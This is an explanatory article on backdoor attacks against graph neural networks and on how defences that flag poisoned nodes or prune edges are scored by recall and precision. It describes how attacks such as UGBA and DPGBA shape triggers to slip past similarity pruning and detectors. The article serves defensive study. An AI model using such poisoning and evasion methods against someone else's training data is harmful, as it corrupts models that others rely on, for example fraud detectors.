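# Defending graph neural networks against backdoor attacks: what recall and precision show

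## How a graph backdoor works and how defences are scored

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in which the links between items carry information, such as citations between papers, follows between accounts or bonds between atoms. In a backdoor attack, which is a kind of data poisoning, the attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to the graph on which someone else will train a GNN, and links it to a class of the attacker's choosing. The trained model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger but assigns the attacker's class to inputs that contain it. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who poisons the transaction records used to train a fraud detector and could later attach the trigger to illegal activity to avoid detection.

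Attacks of this kind date from about 2021, and defences followed within a couple of years. Most of the defences look for the planted nodes, so we can judge them like any other detector, by how many of those nodes they find and how many harmless nodes they flag.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In the graphs discussed here, each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. If a node represents a scientific paper, the list might record which words from a fixed dictionary occur in the text. *N* is the number of nodes, *X* is the table of all features (one row per node), and *A* is the adjacency matrix, an *N* × *N* grid with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 everywhere else.

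A GNN computes a representation of each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, an operation known as message passing. The usual test model is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2016. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-\frac{1}{2}}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-\frac{1}{2}}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the node representations that enter layer $l$, starting with the raw features, $H^{(0)} = X$, and $W^{(l)}$ is the matrix of weights that training adjusts. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so it keeps some of its own features. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of node degrees (the number of edges at each node, including the self-edge), and dividing by the square roots of the degrees keeps well-connected nodes from dominating the sum. The function $\sigma$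 is non-linear and typically sets negative numbers to zero. After the last layer, a softmax turns the output into class probabilities. With two layers, the standard depth in these experiments, a node's prediction depends on the features of nodes up to two steps away.

For a node *i*, the formula gives neighbour *j* a weight of $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their degrees, counting each node's link to itself. This helps an attacker because a planted neighbour with few links gets a large weight. For example, a node in the citation graph Cora has about four neighbours on average. If an attacker links such a node to one member of a three-node trigger whose members all link to each other, the target node's degree becomes 6 and the trigger node's becomes 4. The trigger node's features then enter the sum with weight $1/\sqrt{24}$, or 0.20, while the target's own features get 1/6,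 or 0.17. The attacker also chooses the trigger node's feature values.

In node classification, a GNN labels individual nodes of one large graph, for instance by assigning each paper a research field. In graph classification, it gives each whole graph a single label, such as toxic or harmless for a molecule. Backdoors exist for both tasks, and also for predicting missing links, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) credits Zaixi Zhang and colleagues (2021) with the first backdoor on graph classification, in which the attacker inserts the trigger into a test graph and the model then mislabels that graph. According to *Stealthy Yet Effective*, graph-level attacks are harder to carry out stealthily because the attacker has to shift the representation of an entire graph, whereas a node-level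 attack only has to exploit message passing in one neighbourhood. Defenders look for bad graphs in a collection when the attack is graph-level, and for a few bad nodes inside a single graph when it is node-level.

### Planting a node-level backdoor

*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the general scheme. The attacker first chooses some nodes of the training graph, called target nodes (Yang and colleagues call them victim nodes). The attacker then attaches a trigger to each target node. A trigger is a small subgraph of new nodes, called trigger nodes, and in most experiments it has three of them. The number of edges connecting a trigger to its target node varies. Yang and colleagues observed that one attack used a single edge on Cora and three on a larger graph. Finally, the attacker labels every target node as the target class,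 whatever its true class.

Somebody then trains a GNN on this graph in the ordinary way, which amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{v \in V_C} \ell\big(f(v), y_v\big) + \sum_{v \in V_B} \ell\big(f(\tilde{v}), y_t\big)$$

where $V_C$ is the set of clean labelled nodes with their true labels $y_v$, $V_B$ is the set of target nodes, $\tilde{v}$ is a target node with its trigger attached, $y_t$ is the target class and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The target nodes may come from every class and have little in common apart from the trigger. Associating the trigger with the target class is the easiest way for the model to fit their labels, and the clean nodes give it no reason not to. At test time the attacker attaches a trigger to a new node, and the model assigns that node to the target class.

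Dai and colleagues argue that this attack is practical on a social network. Changing the links or profiles of existing users is hard because the attacker does not control them, but anybody can open fake accounts and connect them to real ones. An attacker could also introduce false labels by filing user reports, since platforms that hunt for malicious users get many of their labels from these reports.

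How well a backdoor attack works depends heavily on the attack budget, meaning the number of target nodes and the size of each trigger. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, Dai and colleagues raised the number of target nodes from 80 to 2,400 and kept the triggers at three nodes. The success rate rose from 37.4% to 94.8% for an attack with learned triggers, and it rose from 0.06% to 75.5% for one with random triggers.

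### What the attacker and the defender know

In the standard grey-box threat model, the attacker can read the training graph and add to it within the budget, but does not know which GNN the defender will train. Attackers who optimise their triggers therefore do so on a surrogate, a substitute model of their own, and rely on the triggers also working on the defender's GNN.

The defender receives the poisoned graph with all its nodes, edges, features and labels, and has no clean copy to compare it with. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the defender does not know which nodes are target nodes or which class is the target class. It notes that defenders typically do not know the number of target nodes either, which is a problem for any method that has to decide in advance how many to flag. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and Chen,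 2026) assumes that the type of attack is also unknown, so the defender cannot assume that there are any trigger nodes to find. Later the defender has to classify the nodes of an unseen graph, and some of those nodes may carry triggers.

### The attacks that serve as tests

Nearly all papers on defence use attacks from the same short list. The oldest is SBA, from Zaixi Zhang and colleagues (2021), which attaches the same randomly generated subgraph to every target node. Its trigger is not optimised, so SBA is usually weak, but not always. On the image graph Flickr, Zhang and Dai measured a success rate of 0%, while Yang and colleagues, who tuned their attacks for strength beforehand, measured 90% with the same number of target nodes.

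GTA, which Zhaohan Xi and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the random subgraph with a trained generator that makes a different trigger for each node. The generator is trained only to make the attack succeed, not to make triggers look natural, so its trigger nodes tend to differ sharply from the nodes they attach to. A defender can look for these differences because linked nodes tend to have similar features or the same class, which is called homophily.

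Dai and colleagues designed UGBA to close that gap. Training penalises its generator whenever a trigger edge joins nodes with dissimilar features, and the attack selects representative target nodes instead of random ones. With 160 target nodes in the 169,343-paper graph, UGBA succeeded on 97% of triggered nodes, against 75% for GTA.

Zhang and Dai then pointed out a weakness in UGBA. It measures similarity by cosine, which compares the direction of two feature vectors but ignores their length, so its generator could and did produce trigger nodes with abnormally large feature values. Their own attack, DPGBA, trains the generator against a detector meant to distinguish trigger nodes from ordinary ones. This produces in-distribution triggers, whose features resemble those of ordinary nodes. Such triggers are harder for a model to memorise, so DPGBA adds training objectives to compensate. With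 these, it succeeded on 93% to 97% of triggered nodes across four datasets when no defence was used.

The SPEAR attack (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes some of the target node's own features and adds no nodes or edges, so a defence that searches for suspicious links has none to find. In Pan and Chen's tests, it changed about 2% of the feature dimensions, and never fewer than five. Without a defence, it succeeded on at least 92% of triggered nodes in all four of their datasets. How realistic the attack is remains debatable. Zhang and colleagues argue that, on a social network, linking fake accounts to a user is more practical than altering the user's attributes. This is persuasive when the target accounts belong to strangers, but less so when the attacker owns them and can edit their profiles.

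In all of these attacks the attacker also sets the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker picks target nodes that already belong to the target class and only adds the trigger, as *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) explains. The association between the trigger and the target class is then harder to plant, because the model can fit those labels without using the trigger. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that existing attacks generally fail under this restriction, and presents a new one, BA-Logic, that does better. However, Yang and colleagues built clean-label versions of UGBA and DPGBA with one-node triggers that succeeded on 92% and 54% of triggered nodes, respectively, with only ten target nodes and no defence.

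### Datasets and protocol

Four public graphs appear in almost every paper. Three are citation networks, in which nodes are papers and a node's class is its research area. In the fourth, Flickr, nodes are images, and an edge joins two images that share something such as a location, a gallery or a commenting user. The last column below gives the number of target nodes that Zhang and colleagues and Pan and Chen use. These numbers are the most common in tests of defences, although other papers use as few as 10 on Cora.

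| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes | Usual number of target nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 40 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 160 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 | 160 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 565 |

(Several papers print 1,443 features for Cora, and Yang and colleagues list roughly twice as many edges for the three citation graphs because they count each edge in both directions.)

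The experiment follows a design that goes back to Dai and colleagues. Researchers randomly split the nodes into a training graph with 80% of the nodes and an unseen graph with the remaining 20%. The attacker works only on the training graph, and the defender trains a model on the poisoned graph. Half of the unseen nodes then receive triggers to measure the attack, while the other half stay clean to measure ordinary accuracy. Most papers average five runs, but results on small graphs are still coarse. On Cora, each half of the unseen graph has about 271 nodes, so one node changes either figure by 0.37 percentage points in a single run.

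Target nodes make up a small share of the training graph, with 40 of about 2,170 nodes on Cora (1.8%) and 160 of 71,400 on Flickr (0.2%). They make up a much larger share of the labelled nodes, because most nodes in these semi-supervised tasks have no label. Dai and colleagues labelled only 10% of nodes. At that rate, Cora would have 40 false labels and two or three hundred correct ones.

### The scores

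Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test nodes that the trained model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test nodes that it assigns to the target class. A good defence brings the ASR close to zero and keeps clean accuracy about the same as it would have been without an attack.

The ASR can be above zero even for a model with no backdoor, for two reasons. First, some triggered nodes may already belong to the target class, and a model that puts them there is right. Yang and colleagues leave these nodes out of the calculation. Including them would matter most on a graph with few classes. Even the smallest class in PubMed holds 20.8% of the nodes, so a model with no backdoor could show an ASR of more than a fifth. Second, a trigger can work on a model that was never poisoned. When Zhang and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora with the triggers removed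 and then attached DPGBA triggers at test time, the ASR was 34.7%, compared with the 14.3% that random guessing among seven classes would give. DPGBA's triggers imitate the neighbourhood of a node in the target class, which a model with no backdoor also uses to classify nodes. The ASR can therefore stay well above zero even after a defender deletes every poisoned node from the training graph.

Other measures describe the detector, the part of a defence that decides which nodes to flag. Every node in the pool it searches falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. Suppose the pool has 200 nodes, ten of which are poisoned, and the detector flags twelve nodes, eight of which are poisoned.

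| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false positives, FP) |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 186 (true negatives, TN) |

Recall is the share of all poisoned nodes that the detector flags:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{8}{10} = 80\%$$

Precision is the share of flagged nodes that are in fact poisoned:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{8}{12} = 67\%$$

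The false positive rate is the share of clean nodes that the detector flags:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{4}{190} = 2.1\%$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{16}{22} = 73\%$$

Accuracy is of little use for scoring these detectors. The detector in the example classifies 194 of 200 nodes correctly, or 97%, but one that never flagged anything would score 95%. Recall alone can also mislead, since a detector that flags all 200 nodes has a recall of 100%. Its precision would be only 5%, equal to the prevalence (the share of poisoned nodes in the pool). Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the detector, so a detector with the same false positive rate on two graphs can have very different precision on each.

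Recall and precision also depend on which nodes count as poisoned. With three-node triggers, ten target nodes come with thirty trigger nodes, and a detector may find one kind well and the other poorly. Zhang and colleagues write "poisoned nodes" but compute recall and precision for target nodes. Pan and Chen report recall for each kind but no precision. Yang and colleagues report both measures for both kinds. They also run their detector on unattacked graphs, where every flagged node is a false positive and recall is undefined.

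## Why finding most poisoned nodes often means flagging many clean ones

A detector with high recall and a low false positive rate can still have poor precision, because a training graph holds far more clean nodes than poisoned ones. If the detector wrongly flags one percent of the clean nodes, those can outnumber all the poisoned nodes.

### Precision depends on prevalence

Suppose a detector searches a pool of $n$ nodes. Let $p$ be the prevalence, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. The pool contains $pn$ poisoned nodes, of which the detector flags $Rpn$, and $(1-p)n$ clean nodes, of which it flags $F(1-p)n$. Precision is the poisoned part of everything flagged, and $n$ cancels:

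$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

The same relation is often easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

The left side is the number of poisoned nodes flagged per clean node flagged. On the right, $p/(1-p)$ depends only on the graph and the attack budget, while $R/F$ depends on the detector.

OGB-arxiv has about 135,474 training nodes after the usual 80:20 split, and 565 of them are target nodes, so $p$ is about 0.42%. That is 239 clean nodes for every target node. For half of its flags to be correct, a detector must flag target nodes at 239 times the rate of clean ones. For 90% precision, the ratio must be about 2,150.

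With 95% recall, the detector finds 537 target nodes. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 1,349 clean nodes, so precision is 28%. At 5%, it flags 6,745 clean nodes and precision falls to 7%. To reach 90% precision, it can flag only about 60 clean nodes in the whole graph, a false positive rate of 0.044%. Precision is higher on Cora at the same recall and false positive rate because its 40 target nodes are a larger share of its roughly 2,166 training nodes. With 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags 38 target nodes and 21 clean ones there, for a precision of 64%.

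| Graph | Prevalence of target nodes | Precision if $F$ = 1% | Precision if $F$ = 5% | $F$ needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.8% | 64% | 26% | 0.20% |
| PubMed | 1.0% | 49% | 16% | 0.11% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.42% | 28% | 7% | 0.044% |
| Flickr | 0.22% | 18% | 4% | 0.024% |

These figures are hypothetical. In all of them, recall is 95%, only target nodes count as poisoned, and the pool excludes trigger nodes.

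Measured results show the same pattern, but more weakly. Zhang and colleagues ran their detector against DPGBA with 10 to 160 target nodes on Cora and 20 to 320 on PubMed. Precision was lowest with the fewest target nodes on both graphs. On Cora it was 90%, compared with 96% to 100% for larger numbers of targets, and on PubMed it was 85%, compared with 88% to 96%. The Cora figure is rough because, with ten target nodes, a single false alarm changes precision by several points. The detector also sets a new threshold for each graph, so $F$ does not stay constant, although the simplest use of the formula assumes it does.

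A defender can raise the prevalence of poisoned nodes by searching only the labelled nodes, which include every target node but only a minority of the clean ones. If 10% of the clean training nodes in OGB-arxiv had labels, 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would give 80% precision instead of 28%. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both rank only labelled nodes when they look for target nodes. Searching only labelled nodes does not work for trigger nodes, which usually have no labels.

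### Moving the threshold

Most detectors give each node a suspicion score and flag every node above a threshold. Lowering the threshold only adds nodes, so recall and the false positive rate can rise but never fall. Precision rises if the added nodes include a larger share of poisoned nodes than those already flagged, and falls if they include a smaller share. It usually falls, because a useful detector ranks most poisoned nodes near the top, so the nodes further down are mostly clean. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold.

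Yang and colleagues published such a sweep for PubMed, with 40 target nodes. They treated a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring nodes as trigger nodes and the nodes linked to them as target nodes. At the top 1%, recall for target nodes was 97.3% and precision 19.4%. At the top 5%, recall was 99.0% and precision 3.5%, and at the top 15%, recall was 99.4% and precision 2.1%. These averages imply that the number of nodes flagged as targets grew from roughly 200 to 1,900, while the number of actual target nodes among them rose by less than one.

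The false alarms also made the repair less effective. Although recall never fell below 97%, the attack success rate stayed between 35% and 66%, and clean accuracy was at least 3.3 percentage points lower than with the complete method. The repair trains the model to stop predicting the labels of flagged nodes, so when most flagged nodes are clean, the model probably unlearns correct labels and learns little about the trigger. The complete method, which uses its own selection rule instead of a fixed percentage, had 95% precision, 92% recall and an attack success rate of 1%.

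### Why ROC curves hide the problem

Many studies of detectors report a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall (the share of poisoned items flagged) against the false positive rate (the share of clean items flagged). Each rate is calculated within its own group, so the curve stays the same however rare poisoned items are.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) used simulated scores to show how having more negatives lowers precision. They simulated 1,000 positives (the items to find) with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, a simulated classifier had 50% recall and a 16% false positive rate, so it found 500 positives in both cases. It also flagged 160 negatives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the unbalanced data, so its precision was 76% in the balanced data and 24% in the unbalanced data.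 The ROC curve and the area under it, 0.8, were the same in both cases.

They found a similar gap in real data. They tested five programs for finding microRNA genes, which encode short regulatory molecules, on 13,555 candidates from a roundworm's genome. Only 111 candidates (0.8%) were real, which is close to the prevalence of target nodes on PubMed. The program with the largest area under the ROC curve, 0.886, had an area of only 0.054 under its precision-recall curve. Another program had the best precision-recall area, 0.106, but a ROC area of just 0.772. Random ranking would give about 0.5 on the ROC measure and 0.008, the prevalence, on the precision-recall measure.

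The OGB-arxiv illustration looks just as good on a ROC plot, even though 72% of the flagged nodes are clean. The point at 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate is close to the ideal corner, and the area under straight lines from it to the two ends of the plot is 0.97.

It is tempting to conclude that the precision-recall area is always the better summary when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that conclusion. Their argument starts from another form of the precision formula,

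$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{(1-p)F}{q}$$

where $q$ is the share of all items that the detector flags. The ROC area gives equal weight to false positives at every threshold. The precision-recall area divides them by $q$, so mistakes at the very top of the ranking, where $q$ is small, count most. Which area suits a problem therefore depends on what each kind of error costs, and rarity alone does not settle it. If missing a positive is very expensive, an improvement among low-ranked positives may be worth more than one at the top, and the precision-recall area gives it little credit.

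Missed target nodes leave the trigger's association with the target class in the training data, and false alarms can damage the repair, as the PubMed sweep shows. Because a defender has to pick one threshold, recall and precision at that threshold are more useful than the area under either curve.

### A ceiling for detectors that flag a fixed share

Instead of choosing a threshold from the scores, a detector can simply flag a fixed share $q$ of the nodes, as Pan, Chen and colleagues do with the top 3%. Then it flags $qn$ nodes in total. The number of true positives cannot exceed $qn$, and it cannot exceed the $pn$ poisoned nodes that exist. Dividing by the number flagged and by the number poisoned gives

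$$\text{precision} \le \frac{p}{q}, \qquad \text{recall} \le \frac{q}{p}$$

Even with a perfect ranking, some flagged nodes must be clean if $q$ is larger than $p$, and the detector must miss some poisoned nodes if $q$ is smaller than $p$. Precision and recall can both reach 100% only when $q$ equals $p$.

No single value of $q$ suits every graph. Flagging 1% of OGB-arxiv means flagging 1,355 nodes when only 565 are target nodes, so precision cannot exceed 42%. On Cora, 1% is about 22 nodes but there are 40 target nodes, so recall cannot exceed 54%. A defender could avoid these limits by setting $q$ to the share of nodes that are targets, but usually does not know that share. The detector would also flag a fraction $q$ of the nodes in a graph that nobody had attacked.

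### Where false alarms come from on graphs

Many detectors look for nodes that differ from their neighbours, but ordinary nodes can differ too. A paper that applies statistics to genetics, for example, may cite mostly biologists. Pan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, clean nodes averaged 0.83 and UGBA's target nodes 0.71. On Cora, the averages were only 0.18 and 0.13. They also prove, under some assumptions, that target nodes have lower similarity on average than clean nodes. However, the number of false alarms depends on how much individual clean nodes vary around their average. On Cora, a clean node only 0.05 below that average resembles a typical UGBA target node.

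The contrast between target and clean nodes can also shrink on heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. Zhang and colleagues score a node by how much its prediction changes when they remove edges at random. On Cora, UGBA's target nodes scored 12.7 on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for clean nodes with one to three links. On Texas, a heterophilic network of 183 web pages, the corresponding scores were 4.1 and 0.7 to 1.5. In a separate test on Texas with 20 target nodes, the detector had 80% recall and 70% precision, even though more than a tenth of the nodes were targets.

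This kind of score is less reliable for nodes with few links because each neighbour contributes so much to their representation. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that edge removal shifts a clean node's representation by more than a given distance, and the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of neighbours that remain. Yet on all nine graphs they measured, clean nodes with two links scored higher on average than clean nodes with one. This is probably because the method restores a node's edges whenever random removal has taken all of them, which protects nodes that have only one edge to lose. In every case, clean nodes had much lower average scores than target nodes, but a low average doesn't rule out many false positives. On OGB-arxiv, if only 0.42% of the clean nodes had unusually high scores, they would be as numerous as all the target nodes.

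Other clean nodes are natural outliers, such as a paper with rare vocabulary or a hub with unusually many links. Yang and colleagues allow for a long tail of high scores among clean nodes, and ignore a label unless at least five high-scoring nodes share it. When they lowered that minimum to one node on Cora, precision for trigger nodes fell from 97% to 85%. They explain that isolated noisy nodes and groups associated with hubs can then be flagged. In five runs on PubMed without an attack, their detector flagged eleven nodes in total, three of which were among the 5% of nodes with the most links.

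Finally, a detector can flag clean nodes because they are near a trigger. In a two-layer GNN, a trigger node influences not only its target node but also the target's clean neighbours, which are two steps away from the trigger. Some detectors add to this effect by passing suspicion scores along edges. Yang and colleagues do this so that a suspicious trigger node raises the score of its target node, but they first delete the edges between labelled training nodes to limit the spread among clean ones. Forty target nodes on Cora, with about four ordinary neighbours each, have up to 160 clean neighbours. If a detector found 38 of the target nodes and wrongly flagged a quarter of those neighbours, its precision would be 49% even with no other false alarms.

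### When high recall and high precision can coexist

A detector that flags a fixed share of nodes must produce false positives if that share is larger than the share of nodes that are poisoned. Pan and colleagues write that a hard division into suspicious and clean nodes inevitably produces false positives when so few nodes are poisoned, which is too strong as a general claim. If every poisoned node scored higher than every clean node, a threshold between the two groups would give 100% recall and 100% precision at any prevalence.

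A detector can achieve high recall and precision even if the scores of clean and poisoned nodes overlap slightly. Suppose the two sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width. For 95% recall with a 1% false positive rate, the centres of the curves would have to be 4.0 standard deviations apart. On OGB-arxiv, this would give 28% precision. Raising precision to 90% at the same recall would take a gap of 5.0 standard deviations. The gap would have to be wider for real scores with long tails.

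Some published detectors do achieve this kind of separation. In Yang and colleagues' ranking of labelled nodes, the highest-ranked clean node was on average 37th on PubMed, which had 40 target nodes, and 520th on OGB-arxiv, which had 565. A threshold just above that node would have caught roughly nine in ten target nodes without a false alarm. On unattacked graphs, their detector flagged 0.011% of nodes on PubMed and 0.002% on OGB-arxiv, well below the rates that 90% precision requires in the table above. That comparison somewhat favours the detector, because its five-node minimum often stops it from flagging anything when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues reported 95.6% recall and 96.3% precision against UGBA on OGB-arxiv, which corresponds to flagging about 540 target nodes and 21 clean ones.

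Labels are a second cue that can make up for weaker separation. In a standard attack, all target nodes carry the label of the target class, so a detector that has identified that class can discard suspicious nodes with any other label. If the 1,349 false alarms in the OGB-arxiv illustration with a 1% false positive rate were spread evenly over the 40 classes, only about 34 would carry the target label, and precision would rise from 28% to 94% with no loss of recall. PubMed has only three classes, so the same filter would raise precision from 49% to just 75%. Real classes vary in size, and false alarms may cluster in one of them, so the gain could be smaller or larger. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use labels in this way to decide where to stop flagging. Yang and colleagues then look for trigger nodes among the high-scoring nodes near the target nodes they have identified.

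## Pruning edges by similarity: Prune and SimGuard

A trigger affects a target node only if an edge connects them, so a defender can disable the trigger by deleting that edge, without deciding which nodes are poisoned. Prune, one of the earliest defences against node-level backdoors, works this way. Dai and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as UGBA, an attack whose triggers they designed to withstand Prune.

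### How Prune chooses edges

For an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ with feature vectors $x_u$ and $x_v$, Prune computes the cosine similarity

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\lVert x_u\rVert\,\lVert x_v\rVert}$$

and deletes the edge if the result is below a threshold. Dai and colleagues chose thresholds that remove roughly the least similar 10% of edges: about 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on PubMed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. A variant called Prune+LD (for "label discarding") also throws away the labels of the nodes at both ends of each deleted edge. This matters because a target node still has its false label after losing its trigger.

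Both versions delete edges between dissimilar nodes, which spares clean edges only if linked nodes tend to be alike (homophily). GTA's triggers stand out in such a graph. In a heterophilic graph, clean edges can link nodes as dissimilar as those linked by trigger edges, so pruning may delete many clean edges.

In a toy example, a target paper's feature vector marks nine dictionary words as present. The paper has five clean neighbours and one trigger node. For vectors of ones and zeros, cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts.

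| Neighbour | Words | Shared with target | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger node | 16 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Clean paper A | 4 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Clean paper B | 9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Clean paper C | 16 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Clean paper D | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Clean paper E | 9 | 5 | 0.56 |

Edge-level recall is the share of trigger edges that the defence deletes, and edge-level precision is the share of deleted edges that are trigger edges. With a threshold of 0.1, Prune deletes only the trigger edge, so both are 100%. With a threshold of 0.25, it also deletes the edges to A and B, so recall stays at 100% but precision falls to 33%. Prune+LD would then discard the target's false label and any correct labels on A and B.

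If the attacker gives the trigger node seven of the target's nine words, the node's similarity to the target rises to 7/12, or 0.58, which is higher than that of any clean neighbour. With a threshold of 0.1, Prune deletes nothing, and with 0.25 it deletes two clean edges and misses the trigger edge. A threshold high enough to catch the trigger edge would delete all six edges, for a precision of 17%.

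### Results against dissimilar and similar triggers

In their first test, Dai and colleagues attacked OGB-arxiv with 2,400 target nodes. Prune reduced GTA's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4%, and Prune+LD reduced it to 0.04%. Pruning was less effective against a version of SBA that draws trigger features from a normal distribution fitted to the real nodes' features. That attack succeeded on 70.8% of triggered nodes without a defence, 31.2% with Prune and 15.3% with Prune+LD. Features drawn this way probably resemble real ones closely enough for some trigger edges to pass the threshold.

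Their main experiment used much smaller budgets, from 10 target nodes on Cora to 160 on OGB-arxiv. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three types of GNN.

| Attack | Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | None | 90.3 | 86.6 | 88.6 | 75.0 |
| GTA | Prune | 17.6 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| GTA | Prune+LD | 18.4 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 0.03 |
| UGBA | None | 97.0 | 92.3 | 97.4 | 96.6 |
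| UGBA | Prune | 98.9 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| UGBA | Prune+LD | 95.3 | 93.1 | 96.8 | 91.0 |

Under Prune+LD, GTA still has rates of 18% on Cora and 22% on PubMed. These may just be the rates for a model with no backdoor, since both versions of SBA end up at almost the same levels, 16% to 17% on Cora and 22% on PubMed.

UGBA survives pruning because its training loss adds a penalty of $\max(0,\,T - \text{sim}(u,v))$ for every trigger edge. The penalty is zero once the similarity reaches $T$, which Dai and colleagues set to 0.5 on Cora, PubMed and Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. These values equal or exceed Prune's thresholds on all four graphs. In their tests on PubMed, the attack only worked with $T$ above 0.2, Prune's threshold for that graph. A defender could raise the threshold, but clean neighbours on Cora are often dissimilar too, so a threshold above 0.5 would probably delete most of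 its edges.

Zhang and colleagues report the same attack success rates under Prune on Cora, 17.63% for GTA and 98.89% for UGBA, even though they state a budget of 40 target nodes there instead of 10. Their PubMed and OGB-arxiv figures for these attacks also match the earlier ones to two decimal places. They probably copied the figures rather than replicating the results. Their results for DPGBA are new. That attack still succeeded 89% to 95% of the time under Prune on all six of their graphs.

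Pruning can also lower accuracy on clean graphs, where there is no attack. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points on Cora and Flickr and 3.3 on OGB-arxiv, but rose slightly on PubMed.

### What fraction of deleted edges are trigger edges

For Prune, Dai et al. and Zhang et al. report attack success and clean accuracy, but not edge-level recall or precision. A success rate near zero against GTA on OGB-arxiv implies that Prune cut nearly all the edges the attack relied on, so recall must have been high. The success rate does not show how many clean edges Prune also deleted.

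The 10% rule limits how high precision can be. A random sample of 80% of the nodes keeps about 64% of the edges, because both ends of an edge have to be in the sample. If one edge attaches each three-node trigger to its target node and all three trigger nodes link to each other, each target node adds four trigger edges. The last column below shows the result if Prune deletes all the trigger edges.

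| Graph | Target nodes | Clean training edges | Trigger edges | Edges deleted | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 3,475 | 40 | 351 | 11.4% |
| PubMed | 40 | 28,376 | 160 | 2,854 | 5.6% |
| Flickr | 80 | 575,844 | 320 | 57,616 | 0.6% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 746,396 | 640 | 74,704 | 0.9% |

Even a perfect similarity ranking would therefore delete more than 100 clean edges for each trigger edge on the two large graphs. A GNN can tolerate this better than losing the same share of its nodes, since most nodes keep other neighbours and all keep their own features. This is probably why accuracy falls by only a few points despite such low precision.

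### GNNGuard: weakening edges instead of deleting them

A defender can also reduce the influence of dissimilar neighbours without removing them. *GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) weights each neighbour by its similarity to the central node, relative to the similarities of the other neighbours. It recalculates these weights from the node representations at each layer and can still drop an edge whose weight is very low.

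In the toy example, six equally weighted neighbours each contribute 17%. If weights are proportional to similarity, the dissimilar trigger node's share drops to 4%. But the trigger node that copies seven of the target's words gets 25%, more than any clean neighbour, so reweighting makes that attack stronger.

Zhang and Zitnik designed GNNGuard to defend against attacks that alter a graph's edges so that a model misclassifies chosen nodes. In one of their tests on Cora, such an attack reduced accuracy from 82.6% to 41.0%. GNNGuard raised it to 66.5%, compared with 52.0% for GNN-Jaccard, which deletes edges between dissimilar nodes.

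GNNGuard's results against backdoors resemble Prune's. Zhang and colleagues tested it on OGB-arxiv and measured attack success rates of 0.04% for GTA and 95% for both UGBA and DPGBA. It did better than Prune against UGBA on Cora, where the success rate was 43%, but on their other five graphs UGBA succeeded on at least 94% of triggered nodes. Clean accuracy on Cora was 78% to 79%, about five points lower than without a defence.

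### Pruning a condensed graph

Pruning is poorly suited to backdoors that leave no trigger edges behind. Graph condensation replaces a large training graph with a small synthetic one on which a GNN can learn almost as well. One method, GCond, reduces a Reddit graph from 153,932 training nodes to 154. *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who provides the condensed graph as a service. The attacker attaches triggers to the original graph and keeps updating them during condensation, so their effect carries over into the synthetic nodes.

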